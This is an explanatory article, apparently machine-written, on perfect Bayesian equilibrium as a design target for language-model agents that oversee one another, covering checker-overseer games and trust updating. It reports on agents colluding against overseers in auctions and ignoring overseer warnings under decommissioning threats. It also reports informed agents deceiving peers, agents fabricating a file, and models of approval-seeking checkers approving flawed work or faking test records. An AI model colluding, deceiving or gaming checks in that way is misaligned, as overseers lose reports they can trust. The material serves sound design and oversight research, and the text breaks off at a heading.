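# Perfect Bayesian equilibrium as a design target for language-model agents that oversee one another

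## Agents that judge one another's work

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Roughly, a group is in such an equilibrium when each member does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow, by the rules of probability, from what it has observed and how the others behave. Economists developed the idea for people and firms. Since 2025, a few research teams have adopted it, or a closely related concept, as a target for groups of AI agents. It is attractive because agents that check each other's work must each judge how far to trust the rest, and PBE defines precisely what it would mean to judge well and act on that judgement.

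### Language-model agents and their overseers

A language model produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when engineers surround it with software that lets it act. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists tools, communication protocols and a memory that retains context as parts of this software. At a workshop run by the AI company Anthropic, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded a shorter definition, "models using tools in a loop". The loop matters because the model acts, reads the result and picks its next action without a person approving each step.

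Organisations that run one agent tend to end up with several. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that processes new employees and needs a second agent to open their accounts and a third to set up their pay. In other groups, the agents all work on the same task and check each other. Much of the evidence on these groups comes from medicine. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) tests a set-up in which three agents with different specialist roles each analyse an exam question alone. Each agent then reads a short report that combines their analyses and keeps or changes its answer, and a final step settles on a single answer.

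Those three agents are peers. A checker is an agent assigned to judge another's work. The overseer is the person or system that acts on the group's verdict, such as a clinician in a hospital. The clinician sees an answer and perhaps a count of votes, but can't redo the work because the group was meant to save the clinician from doing it.

Agents that are good individually can still form a bad group. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describes a public experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The remaining agents took the file as evidence that the list had once existed, and the whole group tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them there had never been one.

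*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) describes a dilemma for agents that delegate. An agent that accepts unreliable work spreads errors, but one that verifies all of it defeats the purpose of delegating. Sometimes an agent cannot check at all, because it knows too little to tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that a peer's track record is then a better guide than the plausibility of its latest message.

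Their experiments show that a model that relies on its peers indiscriminately can do worse than one working alone when those peers are wrong. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, on mathematics problems with two peers' worked answers in view. It got 86.5% right, but only 48.7% when both peers were wrong. The same model trained to work alone got 64.9%. The model trained with peers lacked a usable reliability belief, which is a probability that a given peer is accurate or honest.

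### A diagnosis under review

Suppose a hospital's software proposes a diagnosis of bacterial pneumonia, and three agents review it. The first reads the chest X-ray and the second reads the blood tests. The third reads the patient's history and the other two agents' reports, then approves or rejects the diagnosis.

This is a game in the technical sense. It has players, actions available to each player, rules about who sees what and when, and a payoff for every player at every outcome, such as 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A payoff is only a number that ranks outcomes, so we can assign one without assuming that the software enjoys being right.

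The X-ray finding is private information, because only the first agent has it until it reports. That agent's accuracy is private too, and since it stays the same from case to case it belongs to the agent's type, a fixed private characteristic that others can only infer. Let there be two types. An accurate agent's finding matches the truth 90% of the time, an erratic agent's 60%. (Types can also differ in aims. An agent that favours approval whatever the truth would be another type.)

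A strategy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it could face. Two examples are "report what the X-ray shows" and "report in favour whatever the X-ray shows". A prior is the probability assigned to something before seeing the evidence. We assume a prior of 70% that the software is right in such a case, and a prior of 50% that a reviewing agent is accurate.

Now the first agent reports against the diagnosis, and the history contains nothing useful. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the diagnosis is right:

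P(right | objection) = P(objection | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(objection | right) × P(right) + P(objection | wrong) × P(wrong)]

If the third agent were certain that its peer is accurate, this would be 0.1 × 0.7 ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.21. Other reliability beliefs give other answers to the same objection:

| Belief that the peer is accurate | Chance that its finding is correct | Probability that the diagnosis is right | Better verdict |
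|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0.21 | Reject |
| 50% | 75% | 0.44 | Reject |
| 33% | 70% | 0.50 | Either |
| 10% | 63% | 0.58 | Approve |
| 0% | 60% | 0.61 | Approve |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the right verdict changes as the belief passes one third. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), a design for agents that must decide when to consult others, gives a general formula for this threshold. Consulting improves accuracy when the probability that the source is trustworthy exceeds δ ÷ (ρ + δ − κ), where κ is the agent's accuracy on its own, ρ is its accuracy when it relies on a trustworthy source, and δ is the accuracy it loses by relying on an untrustworthy one. In the example, κ is 0.7 because approving every proposal is right 70% of the time, ρ is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, which again gives one third. An agent that is more accurate on its own should be more confident that a peer is trustworthy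 before deferring to it. If the software were right in 80% of cases, for example, the threshold would rise to two thirds.

What an agent should believe depends on its peers' strategies as well as their types. Suppose the second agent now objects too, and the third agent began with even odds on the accuracy of each peer. If the second agent's strategy is to report what the blood tests show, the probability that the diagnosis is right drops from 0.44 to 0.21. If its strategy is to repeat the first agent's report, the probability stays at 0.44, because once the first agent had objected, the second would object whether or not the diagnosis was right. The second agent's message could be identical in both cases. The strategy that serves an agent best depends in turn on what its peers will believe when they read its report. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, along with beliefs where the concept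 includes them, that are mutually consistent in this sense.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which goes back to papers the economist John Harsanyi published in 1967 and 1968, covers players who do not know each other's types. Each type's strategy must be the best on average over the types the others might have. In games where players move in turn, this still allows threats that a player would not want to carry out. Suppose the third agent's strategy is to scrap the whole review if anyone objects, which would leave everyone worse off, including itself, and its peers therefore never object. This can be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium because the threat never has to be carried out. PBE excludes it by requiring each strategy to be the best available at every point in the game, including points that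 play never reaches. PBE also requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

### Forecasts and standards

People use equilibrium concepts for two different purposes, one of which is prediction. For example, an economist who wants to predict what two rival petrol stations will charge looks for prices at which neither station gains by changing its own. If the stations charge something else, the forecast was wrong.

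The other use of an equilibrium concept is as a standard that a system is built to meet. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025) prompts each language model to form a belief about the other models' answers and then give the answer that maximises expected utility, in line with Bayesian Nash equilibrium. *Belief-Driven Multi-Agent Collaboration via Approximate Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Social Simulation* (2026) aims for PBE itself and, because exact calculation is intractable, has a language model estimate the result.

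Agents that misbehave fall short of a standard without refuting it, and the shortfall can be measured. Chu and Huang measured it for a single agent with imperfect partners. They computed the cheapest course of action in 324 scenarios of three decisions each, then counted how often models took it at every stage. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 96.9% of scenarios and Qwen3.8 27B in 56.5%. Unlike a forecast, a standard can also fail when a system meets it in full but still does what nobody wanted. For agents that oversee one another, this could happen in two obvious ways.

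### Groupthink, collusion and their cures

Groupthink is agreement that forms because agents discount or withhold their own evidence. It can arise from an information cascade, in which each agent rationally ignores its own evidence and follows earlier decisions. Collusion is coordination among agents that benefits them or their aims, against the overseer's interest.

Nguyen and colleagues found something very like groupthink in groups of agents answering medical exam questions. On questions from the United States medical licensing exam, consultation raised the share of unanimous votes from 56–90%, depending on the model, to 84–97%, and the unanimous answers became less accurate. Across that exam and a Vietnamese one, an agent outvoted two to one switched to the majority's answer in 59–72% of cases when it had been right and 63–78% when it had been wrong, so a switch was very weak evidence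 about which answer was correct. An overseer who looked only at the final votes could not tell which unanimous answers had begun as two-to-one splits. On the American questions, those answers were correct 58–63% of the time, compared with 81–94% when the agents had agreed from the start.

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied six medical systems over 14,400 cases and found that a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of them. The 14,400 cases include the many that had no correct minority view to suppress.

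*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that apparent consensus may come from independent evidence, but also from repetition, correlated sources or collusion. Collusion would undermine many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe, because they use some AI systems to check others and so depend on those systems not cooperating against the people in charge (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025).

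More communication can counter groupthink by spreading evidence held by one agent to the rest. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a group in which an outvoted agent hides its disagreement with probability c. In the model, discussion can correct a wrong majority only if c is below γ ÷ (γ + a), where γ is the net rate at which visible dissent moves agents towards the right answer, and a is the rate at which agents that publicly conform also adopt the majority's view privately. With the paper's illustrative values, γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the limit is about 0.55. In the paper's experiments with real models, instructing agents not to withhold dissent increased the gain from discussion.

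But agents can also use a channel meant for sharing evidence to make deals with each other. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five seller agents trade with five buyers in a market where the competitive price was $90. Sellers that could message each other tried to coordinate significantly more often, and on average they asked for more than $90. The effect on actual trades was less clear, with an average price of $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and overlapping margins of error. These agents had instructions to maximise profit, which a checker normally would not, so the experiment shows that agents can use a channel to try to coordinate, but not how often checkers would do so.

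Making agents suspicious is the natural way to counter collusion. When Agrawal and colleagues warned the sellers that an overseer was reading their messages, the average price fell to $86.24. The warning had no effect once a message from the chief executive threatened sellers with decommissioning over thin margins, and prices then stood near $96 with or without the overseer. But suspicion between peers can lead to mistakes. In the table above, a third agent that assigns only a 10% probability to its peer being accurate approves the diagnosis over the peer's objection, even when the objection is correct.

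Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, observed this drawback in a game. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one that is a trap. One agent learns which room is the trap, and the others do not know that any agent has this information. When the informed agent gave an honest warning, its peers often challenged it, and those that did entered the trap twice as often as those that did not. The agents chose for themselves whether to challenge, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the models that did and those that did not. They also had some reason to be wary, since informed agents behaved deceptively in 73% of all runs, on a broad definition that counts keeping silent.

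A designer therefore cannot simply increase communication or suspicion. How much an agent should defer depends on how its peers behave, and PBE ties the agent's beliefs to that behaviour. Can a group satisfy both conditions of PBE and still fall into groupthink or collusion, and if so, what must a designer add? Can the conditions hold at all for language-model agents, when researchers mostly learn their beliefs by asking them?

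## Sequential rationality and belief consistency defined

Both conditions of PBE apply to an assessment, which consists of a strategy for every agent and a belief at every information set. An information set is a group of situations that an agent cannot tell apart when it must act. For example, an overseer who knows only that a checker approved some work cannot tell whether an honest checker approved sound work or a dishonest checker approved flawed work. These two situations belong to the same information set, and the overseer's belief assigns a probability to each.

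### The two conditions

Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, write an assessment as (σ, μ), where σ stands for all the agents' strategies and μ for all their beliefs. Sequential rationality means that the following holds for every agent, at every information set I where it acts, and for every σ′ that differs from σ only in that agent's own strategy:

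Σ μ(h | I) × U(σ | h) ≥ Σ μ(h | I) × U(σ′ | h)

Each sum runs over the situations h in the information set I. The agent assigns probability μ(h | I) to situation h, and U(σ | h) is its expected payoff from there on if everyone follows σ. The condition requires that no other strategy of the agent's would give it a higher average payoff, weighted by these probabilities, while the others keep their strategies. This also applies at information sets that play never reaches.

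Belief consistency fixes the probabilities themselves:

μ(h | I) = r(h, σ) ÷ Σ r(h′, σ)

Here r(h, σ) is the probability that play reaches h, given the prior and the strategies, and the sum runs over every situation h′ in the information set. This is Bayes' rule again, and it works only when the sum is above zero. If the strategies never lead to the information set, the formula divides zero by zero, and reaching that set is an off-path event.

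The two conditions have to be settled together. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, observed that sequential rationality requires a belief at every information set, because an agent that does not know where it is in the game needs one to work out its expected payoff. But those beliefs depend on how the others behave. Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, therefore calls all beliefs after the initial ones endogenous. They are part of the solution, so an analyst has to propose a whole assessment and then test it. Once the beliefs are consistent, it is enough to check that no agent gains by changing a single action at a single information set.

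### A checker and an overseer

A small game illustrates the test. A checker examines some work and reports "approve" or "reject" to an overseer. The work is sound with probability 0.7, and the checker knows whether it is. With probability 0.8 the checker is committed to honesty, so it approves sound work and rejects flawed work. Otherwise it is approval-seeking and receives a payoff of 1 if the overseer accepts the work and 0 if not. The checker's type is independent of the work's quality.

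The overseer sees the report but not the work's quality or the checker's type, and then accepts the work or audits it. Accepting sound work is worth 1 to the overseer, accepting flawed work is worth −2, and an audit is worth 0.2 either way. If the overseer believes the work is sound with probability q, accepting is worth q − 2(1 − q), or 3q − 2. Accepting is therefore better than auditing when q is above 0.733.

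Suppose first that approval-seeking checkers tell the truth too. Approval would then prove the work is sound, so the overseer would accept everything approved and audit everything rejected. These beliefs are consistent, but the strategies are not sequentially rational, because an approval-seeking checker gets 0 by rejecting flawed work and could get 1 by approving it.

Now suppose that approval-seeking checkers approve everything, and that the overseer believes approved work is only 50% likely to be sound and audits all of it. Accepting would then be worth −0.5, so the overseer is right to audit. The checker cannot do better either, since the overseer will audit whatever it reports. These strategies are sequentially rational, but the beliefs are not consistent, because the overseer's 50% does not follow from the prior and the checkers' strategies. Each condition therefore allows an assessment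 that the other rules out.

The right belief comes from adding up the ways an approval can occur when the approval-seeking checker keeps its strategy of approving everything. Sound work goes to an honest checker with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and to an approval-seeking one with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Flawed work goes to an approval-seeking checker with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The total probability of approval is therefore 0.76, and the work is sound in 0.70 ÷ 0.76 = 92.1% of approvals. A rejection occurs only when an honest checker reviews flawed work.

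| Report | Probability of the report | Belief that the work is sound | Belief that the checker is honest | Value of accepting | Value of auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.76 | 0.921 | 0.737 | 0.763 | 0.2 |
| Reject | 0.24 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.2 |

The overseer accepts approved work and audits rejected work. An approval-seeking checker then gets 1 by approving and 0 by rejecting, so its best strategy is to approve everything. Both conditions hold, so the assessment is a PBE. The overseer's average payoff is 0.628, compared with 0.2 from auditing everything and 0.1 from accepting everything.

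The reports also change the overseer's belief that the checker is honest. An approval lowers it from 0.8 to 0.56 ÷ 0.76 = 0.737, because approval-seeking checkers approve more often than honest ones do. A rejection raises it to 1. Because these shifts come from the checkers' motives, they are harder to work out than updates about a peer that only makes mistakes.

This game has no other equilibrium. Suppose approval-seeking checkers rejected all sound work and approved all unsound work, which would make rejected work as likely as possible to be sound. Rejected work would still be sound only 0.14 ÷ 0.38 = 37% of the time, so the overseer would audit it. Approved work would be sound 0.56 ÷ 0.62 = 90% of the time, so the overseer would accept it. The overseer's best actions are therefore the same whatever approval-seeking checkers do, so those checkers have only one good strategy.

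### When every checker wants approval

Without the honest checkers, every checker is approval-seeking and approves everything. An approval then carries no information, so the overseer's belief stays at 0.7. Accepting is worth 3 × 0.7 − 2 = 0.1, less than the 0.2 from an audit, so the overseer audits.

A rejection is now an off-path event, so Bayes' rule gives no belief for it. The overseer still needs one, because sequential rationality requires it to choose a best action there too. If the overseer believed that rejected work was sound with probability above 0.733, it would accept that work. A checker that wants acceptance would then start rejecting, and the proposed equilibrium would fail. If the probability were lower, the overseer would audit rejected work as well, so the checker would have no reason to change and the equilibrium would hold. At exactly 0.733, the equilibrium holds if the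 overseer breaks the tie by auditing.

This is an awkward basis for an equilibrium because records of the system's normal operation would contain no rejections. A designer could not learn from them what the overseer would believe or do after a rejection.

One remedy is to ensure that every possible report sometimes occurs. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list models in which players observe noisy signals, so no information set is off-path. Software can easily do this by flipping 1% of reports at random. A rejection is then as likely for sound work as for flawed work, and Bayes' rule puts the belief at 0.7. The drawback is that honest reports get flipped too.

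A few honest checkers have a stronger effect. Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, studied communication in which the sender might be truthful. Suppose that one checker in a hundred is honest here and the rest still approve everything. Only an honest checker with flawed work would reject, so the belief after a rejection is 0, as it would be with any smaller positive share of honest checkers. However, the overseer accepts approved work only if at least about 15% of checkers are honest.

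### Which off-path beliefs are reasonable?

Game theorists have long disagreed about what to require after an off-path event, and they use the name PBE for several sets of requirements. Battigalli writes that there is "no universally accepted notion of PBE", despite its widespread use.

The most permissive version is weak PBE. It requires sequential rationality everywhere but applies Bayes' rule only to information sets that play reaches, so any belief after a rejection is allowed. The more serious trouble comes later in the game. Say the overseer responds to an unexpected rejection by forming a belief of 0.5 that the work is sound, then hears from a second checker whose reports are right 90% of the time. If this checker approves, Bayes' rule gives 0.9. Weak PBE would allow 0.1, because everything after the rejection is off-path. For this kind of reason, a weak PBE need not be a subgame-perfect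 equilibrium, as Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, explains. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every self-contained part of the game.)

*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991) is the standard reference for a stricter version. Its main definition covers games played in stages, in which players have independent types and see each other's actions. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) sets out the requirements of that definition. After a surprise, agents must return to Bayes' rule as soon as possible, which gives 0.9 in the example. Their beliefs about different players' types must stay independent, and their beliefs about a player's type may change only in response to that player's own actions. In the review of the pneumonia diagnosis, an unexpected move by the agent reading the blood tests could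 not change anyone's opinion of the agent reading the X-ray.

This last requirement is called "no signalling what you don't know". If a checker never opened the file, its rejection cannot contain information about the work, so the overseer's belief has to remain at 0.7. Under weak PBE, the overseer could treat the same rejection as proof of a flaw. The requirement does not restrict the belief after a rejection in the game above, because the checker there knows whether the work is sound and its report could reflect that.

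Watson gives an example where this changes the outcome. A statement is equally likely to be true or false. A sender picks a test without knowing whether the statement is true, and a receiver sees the test and its result. Acting is worth 1 to the receiver if the statement is true and −2 if it is false, and doing nothing is worth 0. The sender always wants the receiver to act. The sender's best test comes back positive whenever the statement is true and half the time when it is false. After a positive result, the statement has a two-thirds chance of being true, which is just enough for the receiver to act. The receiver therefore acts 75% of the time.

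In one weak PBE, however, the sender picks a perfectly accurate test. The sender has no reason to choose the laxer test because the receiver would take a positive result from it as proof that the statement is false. That belief is absurd because the sender has no private information that its choice of test could reveal. But the belief benefits the receiver, who earns 0.5 on average with the accurate test and 0 with the lax one. A stricter equilibrium concept can therefore remove an outcome that an overseer would prefer. Fudenberg and Tirole's definition for staged games does not cover this game, but the plain consistency condition that Watson proposes does.

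Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium is stricter still. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, gives the formal version: the beliefs must be the limit of those that Bayes' rule would produce if every agent made every possible mistake with some small probability, as these probabilities shrink to zero. Mistakes at different information sets are independent. Suppose checkers that mean to approve everything occasionally reject by accident:

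- If they slip equally often on sound and flawed work, the belief that rejected work is sound is 0.7.
- If they slip ten times as often on flawed work, it is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 3) = 0.19.
- If they slip twice as often on sound work, it is 1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 0.3) = 0.82, and the equilibrium collapses.

Only the relative frequency of the mistakes matters, not how rare they are, and sequential equilibrium does not specify that relative frequency. Its extra strictness therefore has no effect in this game.

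With more agents, sequential equilibrium can restrict beliefs too much. In *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, Merotto and Wolitzky (2026) describe three firms that each decide whether to invest. A firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 1.5. All three are supposed to invest, and the third sees the second firm's choice but not the first's. If the second firm unexpectedly doesn't invest, sequential equilibrium requires the third to treat this as an isolated mistake, so it must still believe that the first firm invested, and invest too. Merotto and Wolitzky's own concept lets the third firm suspect that something affected both of the others. Their concept seems better suited to checkers built on the same language model, because a surprising failure in one is a reason to worry about the rest.

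Their concept replaces mistakes with a ranked list of theories about how the others play. An agent uses the first theory until it observes something the theory makes impossible, then moves to the next and applies Bayes' rule there. The concept allows an overseer to move from "checkers approve everything" to either "checkers sometimes press the wrong button" or "checkers reject work that is beyond saving".

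Bonanno's version of PBE also uses a ranking, which orders the possible histories of the game by plausibility. Konicki and colleagues adopted this version because it is easier to verify by computer than sequential equilibrium. Anyone who adopts PBE as a standard needs a way to tell whether an assessment meets it, and they wrote procedures that check a given assessment for sequential rationality, Bayes' rule and a suitable ranking. They also wrote an algorithm that searches for a PBE in any two-player game, and proved that it works when one player's gain is the other's loss. That condition doesn't hold for a checker and an overseer, and the evidence that the algorithm works in games like theirs comes from experiments.

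### The intuitive criterion

All these definitions restrict beliefs on the basis of information, mistakes or plausibility. The intuitive criterion, introduced in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987), restricts them on the basis of the sender's motives. It applies to off-path messages in a given equilibrium. If a type would do worse by sending such a message than in the equilibrium, even with the most favourable response, and some other type could do better, the receiver should assign the first type zero probability. The equilibrium fails if this change of belief would give some type a reason to send the message.

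The criterion removes nothing in the game where every checker seeks approval. A checker gets 0 in equilibrium and would get 1 if the overseer accepted work the checker had rejected. This is true whether the work is sound or flawed, so the criterion can't exclude either possibility.

Now the checker can attach a full test record to its approval. Producing one lowers the checker's payoff by 0.3 if the work is sound and by 1.2 if it is flawed, because the checker then has to fabricate the record. It is still an equilibrium for all checkers to approve without a record and for the overseer to audit everything, including any work that arrives with a record. The overseer only has to believe that work with a record still has, say, a 0.7 chance of being sound. The overseer would hold exactly that belief if checkers attached records by mistake equally often to sound and flawed work, so this is also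 a sequential equilibrium.

This equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion. A checker with flawed work gets 0 without a record and at most 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 with one, while a checker with sound work could get 0.7 by attaching a record. The overseer should therefore conclude that documented work is sound, and accept it. Checkers with sound work would then attach records, which leads to a different equilibrium in which only sound work is documented and the overseer accepts documented work and audits the rest.

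Critics object that the criterion compares the payoff from a deviation with equilibrium payoffs that the deviation would change. Once sound work comes with a record, an approval without one no longer conveys the same information. The objection does not matter in this example, because undocumented work goes to audit in both equilibria, but it can matter in others.

### What PBE does not require

None of these versions requires the prior to be accurate, and Battigalli's definition even lets agents start from different priors. Suppose that in the first game only 10% of checkers are honest, although everyone believes 80% are. The overseer still computes that approved work is sound with probability 0.921 and accepts it, but only 0.70 ÷ 0.97 = 72% of it is sound. The overseer now earns 0.166 on average and would do better by auditing everything, yet both conditions still hold. PBE does require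 agents to be right about each other's strategies, though other concepts relax even that.

A PBE can also be bad for everyone in it. When all checkers seek approval, the overseer earns 0.2 and the checker 0. If the checker could commit to honest reports, the overseer would accept all the sound work and earn 0.76, and the checker would earn 0.7. But a checker that is free to choose will approve flawed work once the overseer trusts approvals, and an overseer who expects that won't trust them. The bad outcome doesn't depend on the off-path belief. If the checker chose its report by coin toss, both reports would occur, Bayes' rule would determine every belief, and the overseer would still audit everything.

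Finally, every finite game has at least one PBE, as Konicki and colleagues note, but it can have many. This is harmless when the equilibria lead to the same behavior. For example, when every checker approves everything, any belief between 0 and 0.733 after a rejection gives a separate equilibrium, but all of them look identical in practice. In the game with test records, however, the two equilibria give the overseer different payoffs, 0.2 and 0.76, and an instruction to play a PBE does not specify which one to play. If a checker attaches a record because it expects the overseer to accept it, but the overseer follows the equilibrium in which it audits everything, the record reduces the checker's payoff by 0.3 without any benefit. Their strategies come from different PBEs and do not form a PBE together.

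## How an agent updates its belief about a peer's reliability

In the pneumonia review, the right verdict depended on how likely the third agent thought its peer was to be accurate, and the table listed five possible values for that probability. A real agent has to estimate it, often from only the peer's reports and its own opinion of what they claim. It can't be sure of either, so it has to update its beliefs about the claim and the peer at the same time.

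### One report, two unknowns

Let h stand for whether the claim is true or false, t for the peer's type and m for its report. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination of h and t:

P(h, t | m) = P(m | h, t) × P(h) × P(t) ÷ Σ P(m | h′, t′) × P(h′) × P(t′)

The sum runs over every combination of h and t. Multiplying P(h) by P(t) assumes that, before the report, the peer's type is independent of whether the claim is true.

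Suppose an agent thinks a software patch has an 80% chance of working, and a peer examines the patch. The peer is either an accurate type that is right 90% of the time or a guesser that is right 50% of the time. The agent considers both types equally likely before the examination.

| Patch works? | Peer | Before the report | And the peer says it works | And the peer says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
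| Yes | Accurate | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Yes | Guesser | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| No | Accurate | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| No | Guesser | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

If the peer says the patch doesn't work, the agent's belief that it works falls to 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 0.63, and its belief that the peer is accurate falls from 0.5 to 0.13 ÷ 0.38 = 0.34. If the peer says the patch works, the two beliefs rise to 0.90 and 0.60.

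A listener that updates correctly therefore trusts a peer less when the peer disagrees with what it already thinks. This is unbiased, because an accurate peer would object to 26% of such patches and a guesser to 50%. But the listener also lowers its trust when dissent is most useful. If the patch is broken, an accurate peer objects nine times out of ten, and each time the listener lowers its probability that the peer is accurate to 0.34.

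The penalty depends on how confident the listener already is about the patch. If it were 99% sure the patch was correct, an objection would cut its belief that the peer is reliable to 0.18. If it were 50% sure, reliable and unreliable peers would object equally often, so an objection would leave that belief unchanged. An agent with no opinion on a subject therefore can't tell from one peer's verdict alone whether that peer is good at it.

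Philosophers have studied this problem as one of testimony. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes two Bayesian models in which a surprising message, such as "the Earth is flat", makes its source seem less reliable. In the model of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one answers at random. Erik Olsson's model allows any accuracy, from always right to always wrong. If a source gives two different answers to the same question, it must be answering at random in Bovens and Hartmann's model, but it may just be imperfect in Olsson's.

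### How belief and trust reinforce each other

After an objection, the listener's belief about the patch and its belief about the peer depend on each other. If the patch is broken, the peer is probably accurate (64%), and if the patch works, the peer is probably a guesser (83%). An agent that stores only the overall probabilities, 0.63 that the patch works and 0.34 that the peer is accurate, loses the information about how the two are related.

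If the peer runs a fresh test and objects again, applying Bayes' rule to both reports together raises the belief that the peer is accurate from 0.34 to 0.40, because accurate peers repeat themselves more often than guessers do. An agent that kept only one probability for the patch and one for the peer, and treated the two as independent, would instead lower that belief to 0.29. Its belief about the patch would also depend on the order of the reports. One approval and one objection should cancel out and leave that belief at 0.80, but this agent would arrive at 0.77 if the approval came first and 0.75 if the objection did.

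Simulations with Olsson's model take this shortcut. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls the resulting agents naive Bayesians and describes the earlier results for them as disastrous. Those results came from *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018), in which isolated agents received ten reports from a source of unknown accuracy. Some agents revised their trust in the source after every report, while others kept it fixed at 0.66. The two groups ended up about equally wrong, and the agents that revised their trust did slightly worse when the source was good.

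Neither group could handle a source that was usually wrong. An agent that begins with mild trust comes to believe the first false reports. Later false reports agree with that belief, so they raise the agent's trust. Olsson's model can represent a consistent liar, but an agent that starts out trusting one cannot detect the lying from the liar's reports alone. Telling the agents beforehand how often such claims were true helped the updaters somewhat, though errors stayed high in many conditions.

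Von Sydow and colleagues linked 50 agents in a network for 50 rounds and ran each setting 100 times. With evidence that was right 66% of the time, agents that updated their trust in peers approached the truth faster at first, but those with fixed trust later overtook them. Communication helped, but in some runs the agents that updated their trust split into lasting camps, because an agent that distrusts a peer enough will treat its reports as evidence for the opposite. The simulated agents had no motive to disagree, so the split came from the updating rule.

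### Checked outcomes

The loop breaks when something other than the listener's opinion shows who was right. If someone runs the patch after the peer's first objection and it fails, the listener's belief that the peer is accurate rises from 0.34 to 0.64, higher than where it started. If the patch works, the belief drops to 0.17.

With enough checked outcomes, an agent can simply count. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a rule for online marketplaces that is still the simplest computed alternative to joint updating. After r good outcomes and s bad ones, the peer's rating is

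(r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

This is 0.5 before any outcome and 0.8 after seven good and one bad. It is the probability that the peer's next report is right, and it follows from Bayes' rule if the peer has a fixed accuracy, every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, and the outcomes are otherwise independent. (The beta distribution gives the probability of each possible accuracy once the counts are in.)

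Peers can change, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor that shrinks old counts whenever a new outcome arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a peer's estimated reliability is 0.74 if one bad outcome follows seven good ones and 0.81 if it precedes them.

A single count of correct verdicts can still mislead. If 70% of all work is sound, a checker that approves everything is right 70% of the time and earns a rating near 0.7. Separate counts would rate it near 1 on sound work and near 0 on flawed work. *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) models sources with two such accuracies and shows that each follows its own beta rule as long as the truth is always revealed. When feedback is noisy, the estimates of the two accuracies depend on each other and no simple formula exists. With full feedback, human participants learned to use helpful sources, ignore random ones and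 invert the advice of misleading ones, and they partly corrected for a biased one. With noisier feedback, they struggled to notice bias.

Designers of language-model systems have adopted the counting approach. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) changes an agent's score only after an external ruling on whether the agent was right. It keeps a separate score for each subject, so a good record in coding doesn't raise an agent's score in medicine. For high-stakes decisions it uses the lower bound of a 95% confidence interval, which is 0.53 for an agent that was right 7 times out of 8 and 0.78 for one that was right 70 times out of 80. An inactive agent's score moves halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses a version of the beta rule for negotiating agents, in which the language model counts events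 and code does the arithmetic.

Outside rulings on whether a peer was right are expensive, so many systems rely on agents' opinions of each other. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent combines its own evaluation of a peer's messages with testimony from other agents, whose credibility it rates separately. Unless those evaluations include an outside check, the agent is treating its own opinions as evidence of the peer's reliability.

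Jøsang and Ismail describe a fraud in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and by making honest sales first. The praise could raise their ratings because ratings from other users aren't verified outcomes. The honest sales were also misleading, because a record of past conduct predicts future conduct only if the seller behaves the same way whatever the stakes. Belief consistency would require a buyer to consider that a seller might be building a record in order to exploit it.

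### Reports that overlap

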